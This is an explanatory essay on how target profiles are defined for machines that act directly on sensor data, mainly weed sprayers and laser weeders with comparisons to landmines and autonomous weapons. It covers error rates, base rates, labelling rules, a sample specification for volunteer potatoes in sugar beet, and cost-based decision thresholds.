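# Specifying Legitimate Targets for Machines That Act on What They Perceive

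## What does it mean for a machine to have a target?

A spot sprayer is a farm machine that releases herbicide over weeds and keeps its nozzles shut over the crop. It is one of many machines whose software turns sensor readings directly into physical action. Others include sorting robots that grab objects, traps that poison animals, and weapons that strike without a person choosing the moment. The people who build and use such a machine have to decide in advance what it may act on and express that choice in terms of what its sensors can measure. That translation can go wrong in many ways, even when every part of the machine works.

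### From sensor to force

Engineers at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln built a robot to spray Palmer amaranth, a fast-growing weed, among rows of corn. *Targeted weed management of Palmer amaranth using robotics and deep learning (YOLOv7)* (Balabantaray, Behera and colleagues, 2024) describes each step between the camera and the spray. The robot stops and photographs the ground from above. An object detector, here a neural network that the team had trained on greenhouse photographs, draws boxes around the plants. Each box has a label, "corn" or "palmer", and a confidence score. The software discards every box that scores below 25%, a cut-off called the decision threshold.

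For each remaining weed box, the robot must position the nozzle. If the weed lies x pixels across an image W pixels wide, and the motor needs N steps to cross the rail, the nozzle must travel n = xN/W steps. The motor slides it there, a relay closes, a valve opens and liquid falls (water, in these trials). No step in this process requires a person to look at the image. The moving nozzle and its valve are the actuator, the part that performs the physical act.

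The team chose the threshold. Outdoor light was much brighter than the light in the greenhouse photographs, so they had to accept lower scores than they would have liked.

Other sprayers link the detector to the nozzle more loosely. *A Review of Robotic Weeding Modalities for Site-Specific Weed Management* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lays a grid over the image, with each cell matching the ground under one nozzle. A weed anywhere in a cell opens its nozzle, which also sprays whatever else grows in that patch. The image analysis can also set how much is sprayed. *Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying* (Rasool, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) describes a sprayer tested indoors on potted hibiscus. Its computer sends each valve a short "on" or "off" command, and larger plants get a larger dose.

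### A place and time, or a kind of thing

The farmer who runs such a machine picks the field and the afternoon. Sensor readings determine which patch of soil it acts on and the exact second it does so. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British weapons policy organisation, based a classification of weapons on this point in a 2019 discussion paper on target profiles.

With a traditional gun, an artillery shell or an ordinary aircraft bomb, a person decides where and when to apply force. The weapon needs no description of the target, so the target can be anything that has a location. The person may have bad intelligence, and a computer may do the aiming, but a person has still chosen the place and time. Landmines, naval mines, certain guided missiles and missile-defence systems instead apply force to a "what". A commander activates them for some area and period, and they apply force when and where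 sensor input matches a stored description. Moyes calls this sequence, which has no person in it, the sensor-analysis-force process.

A mine can be set off by its victim or by a person who chooses when to fire it. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off but, as Landmine Monitor explains, allows the use of some mines that a soldier fires by remote control.

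Some governments want to distinguish simple "automatic" devices from "autonomous" ones because they consider the simple ones more predictable. Moyes accepts that predictability matters but puts a pressure plate and a futuristic weapon in the same class, because designers of both must decide which sensor readings trigger the use of force.

### The profile and the intention

A machine has a target when it has a target profile, which is the set of conditions on sensor data that make it act, whatever the object really is. The intended target set consists of the things the people responsible want the machine to act on. A profile can only use what the sensor measures. Many landmines respond to weight, certain anti-armour weapons to the shape of a heat source, some torpedoes to sound and some missile defences to radar returns.

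The profile can differ from the intention without causing trouble. *John Deere See & Spray Select*, by Tom Wolf, describes a sprayer that John Deere introduced in 2021 for fields with no crop standing. A spot of green is enough to open the nozzle in line with it, though the intention is to spray weeds. This crude profile works on bare soil, where nearly everything green is a weed, but in a field of young soybeans it would kill the crop.

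The pressure-fuzed landmine is a much worse case. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which describes an intention and gives no weight. The mine itself has a spring that, in Moyes's example, yields under more than about 10 kg, so its whole profile is "more than 10 kg". An enemy soldier fits that profile, but so do a farmer, a child, a cow and a passing cart. The threshold varies by model, and *What is a landmine*, by the demining organisation FSD, gives about 5 kg for some.

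An anti-vehicle mine has a larger charge and a stiffer trigger, and Moyes uses 150 kg as an illustrative threshold. Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002) reports that experts at a Red Cross seminar recommended 150 kg as a minimum, so that people on foot would not set the mines off. The campaign group Landmine Action and Loughborough University then measured the forces that a person exerts while running, skipping or climbing down from a truck, and found that they could far exceed the equivalent of 150 kg. A pressure plate measures force at an instant, and a runner's foot lands with much more force than the runner's standing weight. The experts had also suggested requiring pressure over a significant area, which would add a second condition to the profile, but a loaded bus would meet both conditions just as an army truck would.

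Casualty records are consistent with this, but they count mines and other explosive remnants of war together, so they don't show how many casualties pressure fuzes caused. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) reports at least 6,279 casualties for 2024. Civilians made up 90% of them, and children made up 46% of those whose age was recorded. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 casualties for 2025.

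Designers can tighten a profile. Moyes mentions a system tuned to the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few other objects would match. But a tighter profile also misses real targets whose signals differ slightly from the stored pattern. If unintended objects can still match the profile, the risk that one will grows with each further encounter.

### Counting the errors

A wrong action is an act on something outside the intended target set, which statisticians call a false positive. A missed target is a failure to act on something inside it, a false negative. Four proportions describe how often each occurs:

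- Sensitivity is the share of true targets that the machine acts on. Engineers often call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of non-targets that it leaves alone.
- Precision is the share of its actions that hit true targets.
- The base rate is the share of true targets among all the things it meets.

The counts below are invented. One sprayer, with the same settings throughout, crosses two fields that each hold 10,000 crop plants.

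| | Weedy field | Nearly clean field |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weeds sprayed | 900 | 9 |
| Weeds missed | 100 | 1 |
| Crop plants sprayed (wrong actions) | 100 | 100 |
| Crop plants left alone | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 99% | 99% |
| Base rate | 9.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 90% | 8.3% |

Nine in ten sprays hit a weed in the weedy field, but eleven in twelve hit the crop in the nearly clean field, even though the machine tells the plants apart equally well in both. Each field has 10,000 crop plants, so the 1% error rate leads the machine to spray a hundred of them by mistake, and the nearly clean field has only ten weeds.

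*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general relation. Write b for the base rate, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. Then

precision = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·f).

As b shrinks towards zero, so does precision, unless f shrinks with it. For even half the sprays in the nearly clean field to hit weeds, the machine could wrongly spray only nine of the 10,000 crop plants, a specificity of 99.91%. This problem doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The sprayer handles 99.0% of the plants in that field correctly, and one that never sprayed would score 99.9%.

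Doctors know from screening for rare diseases that when a condition is rare enough, most positive results are false alarms, even if the test is sensitive and specific. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of predictions of violence, credits Altman and Bland with showing this. Ignoring the base rate is an old error, and *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces the name "base-rate fallacy" to Bar-Hillel's 1980 work.

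The same arithmetic applies to weapons. Moyes imagines a weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines, which a commander releases against enemy armour. If it strikes once, the chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. If there are five armoured vehicles and forty-five civilian ones, all equally likely to draw the strike, the chance is one in ten. The weapon's specifications cannot include that figure, because it depends on where and when the weapon is used.

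Real trials seldom yield all four measures. The Nebraska robot passed three times over the same 37 weeds. It sprayed 24, 21 and 22 of them, along with 13, 14 and 14 spots without weeds, and it never sprayed the corn. Those counts give an average precision of 62% and an average sensitivity of 60% (Balabantaray and colleagues report the two averages swapped). They don't give a specificity for bare ground, because the number of empty spots the robot correctly left unsprayed depends on how finely one divides the soil.

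### Three ways to go wrong

All the measures above take the intended target set for granted. But the intention itself may be illegitimate, in which case a machine can do exactly what was intended and still cause harm. A sprayer that is meant to kill a legally protected wildflower, and does so without fail, has made no error as the table defines it. Moyes objects on similar grounds to any weapon whose target profile represents people, because it reduces a human being to a few data points and kills on that basis. Moyes thinks this would be wrong even if every victim were a combatant.

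A different fault arises when the intention is acceptable but the profile does not match it. When a child sets off a mine, the sensor has measured the weight correctly, so a better sensor of the same kind would not have helped. *Target profiles and labels* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021) gives the example of missile-defence systems that struck civilian aircraft because they also fit the profile. People have to change the profile's conditions or keep the machine away from places where unintended people or objects can meet them.

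Or the sensor and its software may misread the scene. The Nebraska robot sprayed bare patches because the detector reported weeds where there were none. Here a better camera or more varied training pictures might help.

With a learned classifier, the last two faults are hard to separate. Strictly, the robot's profile is "any patch that scores at least 25% as Palmer amaranth", and the bare patches met it. One workable test is to suppose the machine had a perfect reading of everything its sensor is meant to measure. If it would still act, the profile is at fault; otherwise, the fault is in the reading.

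This distinction matters for a common argument, made by some governments, that more advanced profiles will make weapons more precise and so spare civilians. Minor answers that precision alone does not reduce civilian harm, since a large bomb can land exactly on its aim point and still kill everyone nearby. Even where the governments are right, their argument addresses only the worry about mismatched profiles and misread scenes. It does not answer the moral objection that no machine should select people as targets, though people who don't share that objection will care mainly about the error rates.

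### When the output is an act

If a photo program labels a dog as a cat, there is time to correct the label, and the correction fully fixes the mistake. Physical actions often leave no time for correction and can't be fully undone. This is the main reason for the design of the rice-field sprayer in *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (Merryman-Smith, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a student project run only in simulation. A weed that the sprayer misses is still there on the next pass, but herbicide on a rice plant destroys it. The sprayer therefore runs a check before opening its valve, which stays shut wherever the detector predicts rice. Some wrong actions are less serious, such as spraying bare soil, which wastes a little herbicide.

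Camera-guided sprayers work too fast for a driver to approve each spray, which removes the other safeguard. John Deere's *See & Spray* page lists the company's camera-guided spraying hardware as standard on its 400R and 600R sprayers from the 2027 model year, so this is ordinary farm equipment. A company representative told Cotton Grower, in *Targeting Weeds in a Blink of an Eye*, that scanning, identification and spraying together take about 0.2 seconds, at up to 12 miles per hour. At that top speed, the boom moves about a metre in 0.2 seconds. The cameras scan 2,500 square feet (roughly 230 square metres) a second, according to Messenger News' *John Deere* (2025). A driver can still stop the machine after noticing damage.

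A buried mine presents a different obstacle. Months or years may pass between when it is laid and when it explodes, which would be ample time for a review, but nobody is watching when a weight sets it off.

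## How is a target written down so that a machine can use it?

Manufacturers of weeding machines have turned the word "weed" into a target profile in four main ways. A machine can target anything green on bare soil, anything green outside the crop row, anything that resembles the weeds in a large set of labelled pictures, or anything that resembles a few photos the grower picks. Each profile includes things nobody meant to target and misses some plants the farmer wants dead.

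### Green on bare soil

John Deere's See & Spray Select uses this rule, which suits fields before a crop comes up and after harvest, when the machine only has to tell plants from soil, straw and stones. Chlorophyll, the green pigment in leaves, makes that fairly easy, because leaves absorb red light and strongly reflect near-infrared light. ONE SMART SPRAY, a sprayer from Bosch and BASF, photographs the ground through a red and near-infrared filter. Barnhart, Proctor and colleagues tested the machine in *Evaluating ONE SMART SPRAY for weed control* (2025) and report that it uses no AI for this job. It can detect a plant as small as 36 square millimetres (6 mm by 6 mm).

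The WEED-IT sensor, made by Rometron, measures fluorescence, the faint light that chlorophyll gives off under a lamp. The sensor's whole target profile can be a single number. For *Smart Soybean Production in Brazil* (2025), Kool, de Jonge and Nieuwenhuizen plotted how often each reading occurred, found the large peak that soil produced, and set the cut-off a little beyond it, counting any reading above 0.18 as a plant.

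Things other than plants can exceed such a cut-off. Barroso (2025), in *Optimizing the Use of Green-on-Brown Precision Sprayers*, drove a WEED-IT sprayer over weed-free fields in Oregon. Where little straw lay on the ground, the sensors never triggered. Where wheat stubble was still standing, the more sensitive setting triggered at least 10% more often than the less sensitive one. The opposite fault appeared in a field six days after harvest, where many of the weeds were prickly lettuce plants with almost no leaves and the less sensitive setting missed most of them.

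The rule also covers more ground than the plant occupies. A WEED-IT user sets a margin of 8 to 12 inches (20 to 30 cm), which the machine sprays before and after each detected weed. The rule exempts no plant species, so the machine would spray a rare wildflower in the stubble because it is as green as a thistle.

### Green outside the row

Once the crop is up, greenness no longer distinguishes it from the weeds. But farmers sow in straight rows, so a machine can use a plant's position to decide whether to treat it as a weed. In a standing crop, ONE SMART SPRAY uses AI to find the bands that the crop rows occupy, rather than to recognise weeds, and sprays anything green between them. In the trials by Barnhart and colleagues, the system could not yet tell weed species apart, but this rule did not require it to.

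Under the row-band rule, a soybean plant that comes up out of line counts as a weed, and a weed that grows inside the row counts as crop, even though it competes with the crop plants beside it.

Kool and colleagues applied the same idea with a sensor that produces no picture. Brazilian farmers commonly drive their sprayers across the rows at an angle of 30 to 45 degrees, so the rows passing under the boom produce a regular pulse in the signal. If d is the distance between rows along the direction of travel, the pulse has a frequency of 1/d. In these trials, d was 0.9 metres at an angle of 30 degrees. The software used a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its repeating parts, to find the strongest repetition with a spacing between d − 0.2 and d + 0.2 metres, here 0.7 to 1.1 metres. It then extended that wave two metres ahead of the sensor, far enough to give the nozzles time to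 respond, and treated any plant reading outside a predicted row as a weed.

The rule works only if the rows are evenly spaced, the crop is large enough to register, and bare ground still shows between the rows. The sensor hardly detected the soybeans just after they emerged, and once their leaves had closed over the gaps, it could not find weeds there. It also gets no pulse when the sprayer drives along the rows. Bad weather and grazing animals left the rows patchy, which made the pulse harder to find. Kool and colleagues call the work a first exploration, and their score measures how well the software predicts the rows, not how many weeds a sprayer would hit.

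ONE SMART SPRAY sprays everything when it cannot find the gaps between crop rows. It did this in one of the Kansas cornfields, where the plants were tall enough for their leaves to hide much of the ground between rows. That default makes sense if the crop tolerates the herbicide, because, as Barnhart and colleagues note, a wrongly sprayed plant then comes to no harm. With a herbicide that kills the crop, the same default would destroy the field. The choice of herbicide is therefore also part of the target definition, because it determines how much the crop depends on the software to avoid being sprayed.

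### Plants learned from pictures

Position does not distinguish a weed inside the row from the crop, and colour is a weak guide when both plants are green. Suh's thesis, *Advanced classification of volunteer potato in a sugar beet field* (2018), describes an earlier Dutch machine that distinguished potato plants from sugar beet mainly by colour. It controlled 83% of the potatoes, short of the 95% its designers required. Developers have since turned to neural networks that learn from labelled pictures. In a standing crop, John Deere's See & Spray classifies each pixel of the camera image as weed, crop or neither.

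The "neither" class includes soil, stones and straw, but also every plant that the people who prepared the training pictures chose not to mark. A network whose only outputs are weed, crop and neither cannot report that a plant is unfamiliar. It will put a species that appears in none of the pictures into one of these three classes, even though nobody decided which one it belongs in.

A class list can define the target by exclusion or by inclusion, and the two give different results when a third kind of plant is present. *Application-Specific Evaluation of a Weed-Detection Algorithm for Plant-Specific Spraying* (Ruigrok, van Henten and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot built to spray potato plants among sugar beet. Some of the fields also contained barley, which Dutch farmers sow to keep blowing sand from damaging the young beet. The rule "spray any plant that is not beet" would kill the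 barley. The team's detector had two classes, sugar beet and potato, and the nozzles opened only for potato, so the robot would spray barley only if the detector mistook it for potato. Under the same rule, the robot would also leave thistles unsprayed. The team also trained the detector on 250 everyday photographs from a public collection so that it would not report plants when something unexpected came into view.

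### The grower's own photos

Carbon Robotics, a company in Seattle, sells the LaserWeeder, which kills weeds with lasers. In 2026 it introduced Plant Profiles, a feature that lets the grower adjust the machine's definition of a weed from the cab. According to the company's *Carbon AI* page, the grower selects two or three photos that show the crop and the weeds in the field, and the machine adapts immediately. The photos adjust the company's Large Plant Model, a network trained on 150 million labelled plants. Paul Mikesell, the founder, told Precision Farming Dealer that the network breaks an unfamiliar plant down into thousands of features and compares them with those of all the other plants it has processed. A farmer who finds Palmer amaranth in a field for the first time can tap on a photo of it, and the LaserWeeder will start killing it.

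Two or three photos can fit many definitions of a target. A picture of a young Palmer amaranth might stand for that species, for all its close relatives, or for any broad-leaved seedling of about that size. The network's earlier training determines which of these the machine targets, and the grower finds out by watching what the laser hits. Mikesell also told AgFunderNews, in *Frontier AI heads to the farm with Carbon Robotics' Large Plant Model*, that the model can predict how a new weed will look from other angles and as it grows. If so, one photo covers growth stages that the grower may not have considered.

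Growers quoted by the company are pleased, but their testimonials don't include error rates. One uses eight profiles for 13 crops, and another has set the machine to target only the problem weeds. The feature also removes a check. In a typical older system, according to Mikesell, the machine flagged any plant it identified with less than 80–90% certainty, and a person then named the plant from the image before it entered the training data. With Plant Profiles, the grower's choice takes effect in minutes, and no second person has to review it.

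### Labels as the working definition

A network learns what "weed" means from photos in which people have marked the weeds. A labeller draws a box or an outline around each plant and picks a name from a fixed list. Training then adjusts the network until its output matches those marks as closely as possible. The labellers' instructions are therefore the working definition, even if "weed" means something else to the farmer or in the sales brochure. *Label Convergence* (2024) treats problem specification as a "zeroth" phase of building a detector, before any work on the data or the model.

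Some instructions specify which part of a plant is the target. For *Towards Efficient and Intelligent Laser Weeding* (2025), three agronomists drew boxes around crops and weeds, then marked a single point on each weed's stem for a laser to aim at. Labellers may also apply rules that are not in the class list. iMerit, a labelling contractor, explains in *Why agronomy expertise is the secret ingredient for weeding robot accuracy* that a specialist labeller treats a plant between the rows as almost certainly a weed and one in line as almost certainly a crop, even when they look alike. A network trained on such labels can learn this rule, including the mistakes it produces.

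Some datasets leave out plants or leaves that the labellers were unsure about. In the *Ground-based imagery dataset for early weed classification in tomato crops*, two weed specialists left a plant unmarked if the edge of the picture cut it off, if it was hard to see, or if they could not identify it with confidence. *A Leaf-Level Dataset for Soybean-Cotton Detection and Segmentation* (2025) includes a leaf only if the experts agreed on its class. These rules keep wrong names out of the data, but they also remove difficult cases that a machine will meet in the field. Ordinary detector training treats unmarked plants as background, so the network learns to ignore plants that the experts couldn't name. If the test pictures follow the same rule, the test score won't show the problem.

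The labellers of *PhenoBench* (2023), a collection of sugar beet images, also skipped any plant that was not completely visible, but the team cut its photos into overlapping patches so that each plant appeared whole in at least one. Another solution is to label uncertain areas separately. Li, Zhang and colleagues did this in *EgoMaize* (2026), a set of 301 close-up photos of maize. Labellers used an "ignore" class, excluded from both training and scoring, for areas where they could recognise maize but could not tell which plant it belonged to or where it ended. All but 19 of the photos had such areas, and on average they covered 23% of the picture.

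Software can produce labels much faster than people can, but it also makes errors. In *Generative AI-based Pipeline Architecture for Increasing Training Efficiency in Intelligent Weed Control* (2024), automatic labelling mislabelled a broad-leaved weed as a sugar beet and left several other weeds unmarked. A sprayer trained on the incorrect label would treat that weed as a crop and leave it unsprayed.

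### When labellers disagree

Li and colleagues measured how much the wording of an instruction affects agreement between labellers. Four labellers independently outlined the maize plants in ten difficult photos under two instructions. Under the first, they outlined each whole plant, including parts hidden by other plants. Under the second, they outlined what they could see, filled in a hidden stretch only where the visible stem on either side made its course clear, and put doubtful areas in the ignore class. The team scored agreement between two outlines as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered, so identical outlines score 1. Average agreement was 0.59 under the first instruction and 0.82 under the second.

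People can agree and still be wrong, so the team also checked the outlines against real plants. They photographed ten maize plants with the leaves pulled aside, then again with parts covered, and compared outlines of the covered plants with the exposed view. The cautious instruction again did better, at 0.80 against 0.69. Both experiments are small, and they concern where one maize plant ends and the next begins, not whether a plant is a weed. But they show that one sentence in the instructions can lead labellers to produce quite different definitions from the same kind of picture.

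The best figures on naming come from wildlife images. *SatoyamaCT* (2026) covers night-time infrared images of animals that damage crops in Japan. Two people independently sorted 1,000 images into 13 categories and agreed on 77.7% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 223 disagreements, only 33 were over which species an image showed. The other 190 involved the categories "unknown" and "false detection". The two people lacked a shared rule for how much evidence a name requires. In 50 cases, the first labeller wrote "unknown" and the second wrote "sika deer". If a machine acted on deer, those 50 animals would be targets under the second person's labels but not the first's.

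Disagreement between labellers doesn't always affect a model's score much. *AgroGround* (2026) tested models that draw boxes around signs of crop disease, and scored each against two labellers' marks on 400 images. Switching labellers changed no model's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, by more than 0.028. This may be because both labellers had trained on the same written conventions.

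Labels can also contain plain mistakes. *WeedNet* (2025) uses pictures from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post and identify wildlife. Experts checked 20 images for each of 84 weed species and found 51 wrong names, about 3%. The *WeedNet* team expects its training method to cope with errors at that level. Yu, Xuan and colleagues, in *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026), tried to measure how much label errors harm a detector's performance. They trained a small weed detector, compared its output with the labels, corrected the labels that looked wrong and trained the same detector again. Its score rose by 5% to 25%, depending on the dataset. They had added some of the errors on purpose, so the gain on ordinary labels may well be smaller.

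The correction software replaced the human label with the detector's best guess wherever the two differed on the plant's identity. This removes accidental labelling mistakes, but it can also erase a distinction that the labellers drew correctly and the detector had failed to learn. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic correction can reinforce a model's existing errors.

### A weed is a status

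Even perfectly labelled pictures cannot always specify a target, because whether something is a target can depend on more than how it looks. The *Manually annotated and curated dataset of diverse weed species* starts from the usual definition of weeds as unwanted plants, but a plant's shape doesn't determine whether it is unwanted. Maize that sprouts among soybeans from grain left by last year's harvest is a weed, which farmers call a volunteer, yet it looks the same as the maize a neighbour is growing for sale. A feral cat can look exactly like a pet, which is a problem for the Felixer, an Australian trap that poisons feral cats. In war, a civilian building can become a lawful target only because of how soldiers use it.

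For a field trial, Kool and colleagues needed volunteer maize in their soybean plots, so they transplanted some. For another, Ruigrok and colleagues planted potato tubers by hand at random spots in their beet field to stand in for volunteers. Strictly speaking, those potatoes were not volunteers, because somebody had wanted them there. The robot still sprayed them, and the trial was fair because the robot responds to potato leaves, which don't show how the tuber got into the ground.

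Many weeds can be identified as targets by appearance alone. Hardly any farmer wants Palmer amaranth in a cornfield, so a machine that recognises the species can in practice treat it as a weed. When appearance is not enough, people have to supply the missing fact. For example, a potato plant in a field sown with sugar beet is almost certainly a volunteer. The camera can identify the potato plant, and the farmer's records show that the field was sown with beet. If a driver takes the robot into the potato field next door with the same settings, it will kill the crop even though it identifies every plant correctly.

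Sometimes a record doesn't help either. When seed left from last year's maize sprouts among this year's, both are the same species in the same field, and only a plant's position relative to the row might distinguish them. A better camera would not help. The farmer can accept the errors or weed by hand.

### A complete definition

A full target definition includes a detector and a threshold, along with a written list of the intended targets and the protected classes. It also states the conditions under which the machine may run, the evidence it needs before it acts, what it does when that evidence is missing, and who may change any part of the definition. If the machine learns from labelled pictures, the definition should also include the labelling rule.

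Volunteer potatoes in sugar beet are a good example because the reasons for killing them are well documented. Suh explains that tubers left in the ground after harvest can survive a mild winter and come up in the next crop, where they compete with the beet and harbour nematodes and late blight, a devastating potato disease. Five plants per square metre can reduce beet yield by up to 16.5 tonnes per hectare. Dutch rules, as Suh described them in 2018, required farmers to reduce volunteer potatoes to no more than two per square metre before 1 July.

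The specification below is an illustration. Its 95% and 5% limits come from Suh, who set them for a small weeding robot. Ruigrok and colleagues later used the same limits and met them in a field test. The barley and the one-image rule come from their robot. The other entries are choices that a farmer and a supplier might reasonably make.

| Part | Volunteer potatoes in sugar beet |
|---|---|
| Intended targets | Every potato plant in a listed field that the farmer sowed with sugar beet this season, from its first visible leaf, however the tuber got there. |
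| Protected classes | Sugar beet at every stage of growth, including plants that are out of line or touch a potato. Barley that the farmer sowed as shelter. People and animals. |
| Everything else | The robot leaves other weeds and bare soil alone. Spraying them is a wrong action, but a cheap one. |
| Operating conditions | The robot is inside the mapped boundary of a listed field. The beet has emerged and its leaves do not yet cover the ground between the rows. The camera hood is down and its lamps are on. The wind is within the limit on the herbicide label. If any condition fails, all nozzles stay shut. |
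| Evidence required | At least one image gives a "potato" score above the approved threshold, and no detected beet plant overlaps the strip that the nozzle would wet. |
| When unsure | The nozzle stays shut and the robot records the position. The farmer checks the recorded plants and removes any potatoes by hand before 1 July. |
| Labelling rule | Labellers mark every visible potato and beet plant, including partly hidden ones. They mark doubtful plants "unsure", and training skips those areas. Each season two people label the same sample separately and compare results. |
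| Permitted error | The robot kills more than 95% of the potato plants and fewer than 5% of all beet plants in the field. After the hand work, no more than two potato plants per square metre remain. |
| Who may change it | The farmer may edit the list of fields and stop the robot at any time. Only the supplier's named agronomist may change the classes, the labelling rule or the threshold. After each such change the robot first runs a trial without force. |

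The percentages are less strict than they look. Ruigrok and colleagues sowed beet 19 cm apart in rows half a metre apart, or about 105,000 plants per hectare if every seed comes up. A 5% limit would allow the robot to kill about 5,000 of them. The limit refers to all the beet in the field, so a developer who counted only the beet that grew near potatoes would get a very different figure from the same day's work.

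The 95% is the share of potatoes that must be killed. As Suh points out, the sprayer will sometimes fail even when the camera correctly identifies a potato, so the detector has to find more than 95% of them. If spraying killed 98% of the plants it was aimed at, the detector would have to find about 97% of the potatoes.

The evidence rule and the error limit may also conflict. Ruigrok's robot opened a nozzle whenever a detected potato overlapped any part of its strip. The rule in the table keeps a nozzle shut if a beet plant is in the way, which protects the crop but spares any potato growing against a beet. If more than one potato in twenty grows that way, the robot cannot reach 95% however good its detector is. The farmer would then have to accept more dead beet, do more of the work by hand, or buy a machine that can place a smaller drop. The earlier Dutch machine that Suh describes released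 droplets of 3.2 microlitres, whereas each nozzle on Ruigrok's robot wets a strip about 10 cm wide.

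## How should wrong actions be weighed against missed targets?

The potato specification lets the robot miss 5% of the potatoes and kill 5% of the beet, but a farmer may care much more about one of those errors than the other. Lowering the decision threshold makes a sprayer hit more weeds but also more crop and bare soil, while raising it spares the crop but lets more weeds through. If people can put a number on the harm from each kind of error, a short calculation gives the best threshold. Estimating that harm correctly is harder, partly because the effects of a missed weed may not appear for years.

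### The break-even probability

Suppose a detector gives the probability p that the object under a nozzle is a weed. Write C_w for the cost of a wrong action and C_m for the cost of a missed target. Opening the nozzle is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)·C_w. Keeping it shut is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p·C_m. The machine should act when acting costs less:

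(1 − p)·C_w < p·C_m

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_w / (C_w + C_m)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general form of this rule, in which the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If they are equal, the machine should act above a probability of 0.5, and if a dead crop plant costs four times as much as a missed weed, it should act above 0.8. The threshold can fall well below 0.5. In Elkan's example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably genuine, because a fraud would cost far more than an annoyed customer.

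The short formula assumes that correct choices cost nothing, which is rarely true, since spraying a real weed also uses herbicide. Suppose one shot costs 1 cent and a surviving weed does 5 cents of damage. The farmer pays for every shot, right or wrong, so spraying is worthwhile when 5p is more than 1, or p is above 0.2. Putting 1 and 5 into the formula gives a threshold of about 0.17, which is too low. C_m should be 4 cents, the damage minus the cost of the herbicide saved by not spraying. Elkan found a similar mistake in the cost table published with a German loan dataset. The table listed a cost for refusing a good customer and none for refusing a bad one, although the bank ends up with the same money either way.

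The formula also treats all wrong actions as equally bad. Suppose missing a potato counts as a loss of 1, killing a beet as 5 and spraying herbicide on bare soil as 0.1. The detector gives a 70% probability that the target is a potato. If the other 30% is the chance of a beet, spraying has an expected loss of 1.5 and holding back only 0.7, so the nozzle should stay shut. If the other 30% is the chance of bare soil, the expected loss from spraying is only 0.03, so the nozzle should open. The detector therefore needs to report the probabilities of beet and bare soil as well as that of potato.

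### When a score is not a probability

A detector's score is calibrated if, among all objects that score 0.7, 70% are targets, and likewise for every other score. Many scores are not calibrated. Elkan discusses a simple kind of classifier whose scores tend to be too close to 0 or 1, although it usually ranks examples in the right order. With such a detector, a developer can choose the threshold by trying several values on labelled examples and keeping the one that gives the lowest weighted total of wrong actions and missed targets.

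Calibration can also fail when a machine moves to a new field, because the probability that a plant is a weed depends on the base rate. In the earlier example, the odds that a plant was a weed were 100 times higher in the weedy field than in the nearly clean one. Suppose a plant scores 0.9 in the weedy field, which means odds of 9 to 1 that it is a weed. A plant that looks exactly the same in the nearly clean field has odds of 0.09 to 1, or a probability of about 8%. If the two errors are equally bad, the machine should spray the first plant and spare the second. Elkan proved the general version of this correction, which assumes that the weeds and the crop each look the same in both fields and that only their proportions differ.

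### Capping an error

People who cannot agree on how much worse a wrong action is than a missed target can instead set a limit on wrong actions. A farmer might accept the loss of at most 1% of the crop plants, and the developer would look for the rule that hits the most weeds within that limit. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the mathematics of this approach for statistical tests in the late 1920s and early 1930s. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026) describes them as giving up judgment about individual cases in return for control of long-run error rates. It also notes that the method has been of practical use mostly where people already know a good deal about what they are testing, as in industrial quality control.

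A cap on the share of crop plants sprayed doesn't depend on how many weeds there are, so it can hold from one field to the next. But for the same reason, it can lead to poor decisions. In the nearly clean field, the sprayer would stay within a 1% cap while hitting eleven crop plants for every weed, a ratio few farmers would accept if they saw it stated.

The error without a cap can also grow too large. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, show this with COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records used to study predictions of reoffending. They applied a standard method that caps one error at 25% to 1,000 random splits of the data. The capped error was typically below 25%, but the other was well above it. Adding a second cap does not necessarily help, because if the two classes look too much alike, no threshold can satisfy both caps, even when the distribution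 of scores in each class is known exactly.

The potato robot did satisfy both. Ruigrok and colleagues report that it sprayed 96% of the potatoes and 3% of the beet in their field test, and they compare it with an earlier machine that controlled 77% of the potatoes and killed 1% of the beet. By the specification, the newer robot passes and the older one fails. By cost, the answer depends on the field. At about 105,000 beet plants per hectare, the newer robot kills some 2,100 more of them. If there are 50,000 potato plants per hectare, it also kills 9,500 more potatoes, which is probably a good exchange. If there are only 1,000, it kills 190 more, and the older machine may be the better choice. (The machines worked in different fields, so their real difference may be larger or smaller.)

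### Paying to abstain

A machine that is unsure can also leave the decision to someone else. C. K. Chow gave the standard rule for this in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes its simplest form, in which either error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of c, which must be less than one half. The machine acts if p is above 1 − c, leaves the object alone if p is below c, and abstains in between. If c is 0.2, it acts above 0.8 and asks for help between 0.2 and 0.8.

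The same reasoning works when the errors have different costs. If abstaining costs A, it is the cheapest choice when

A / C_m < p < 1 − A / C_w.

Suppose killing a crop plant counts as a loss of 9 units, missing a weed as a loss of 1, and sending a worker to look as a loss of 0.5. Without the worker, the machine should act when the probability that the plant is a weed is above 0.9. If it can send the worker, it should act only above about 0.94 and ask when the probability is between 0.5 and 0.94. If the visit counts as a loss of more than 0.9 units, the machine should always decide for itself.

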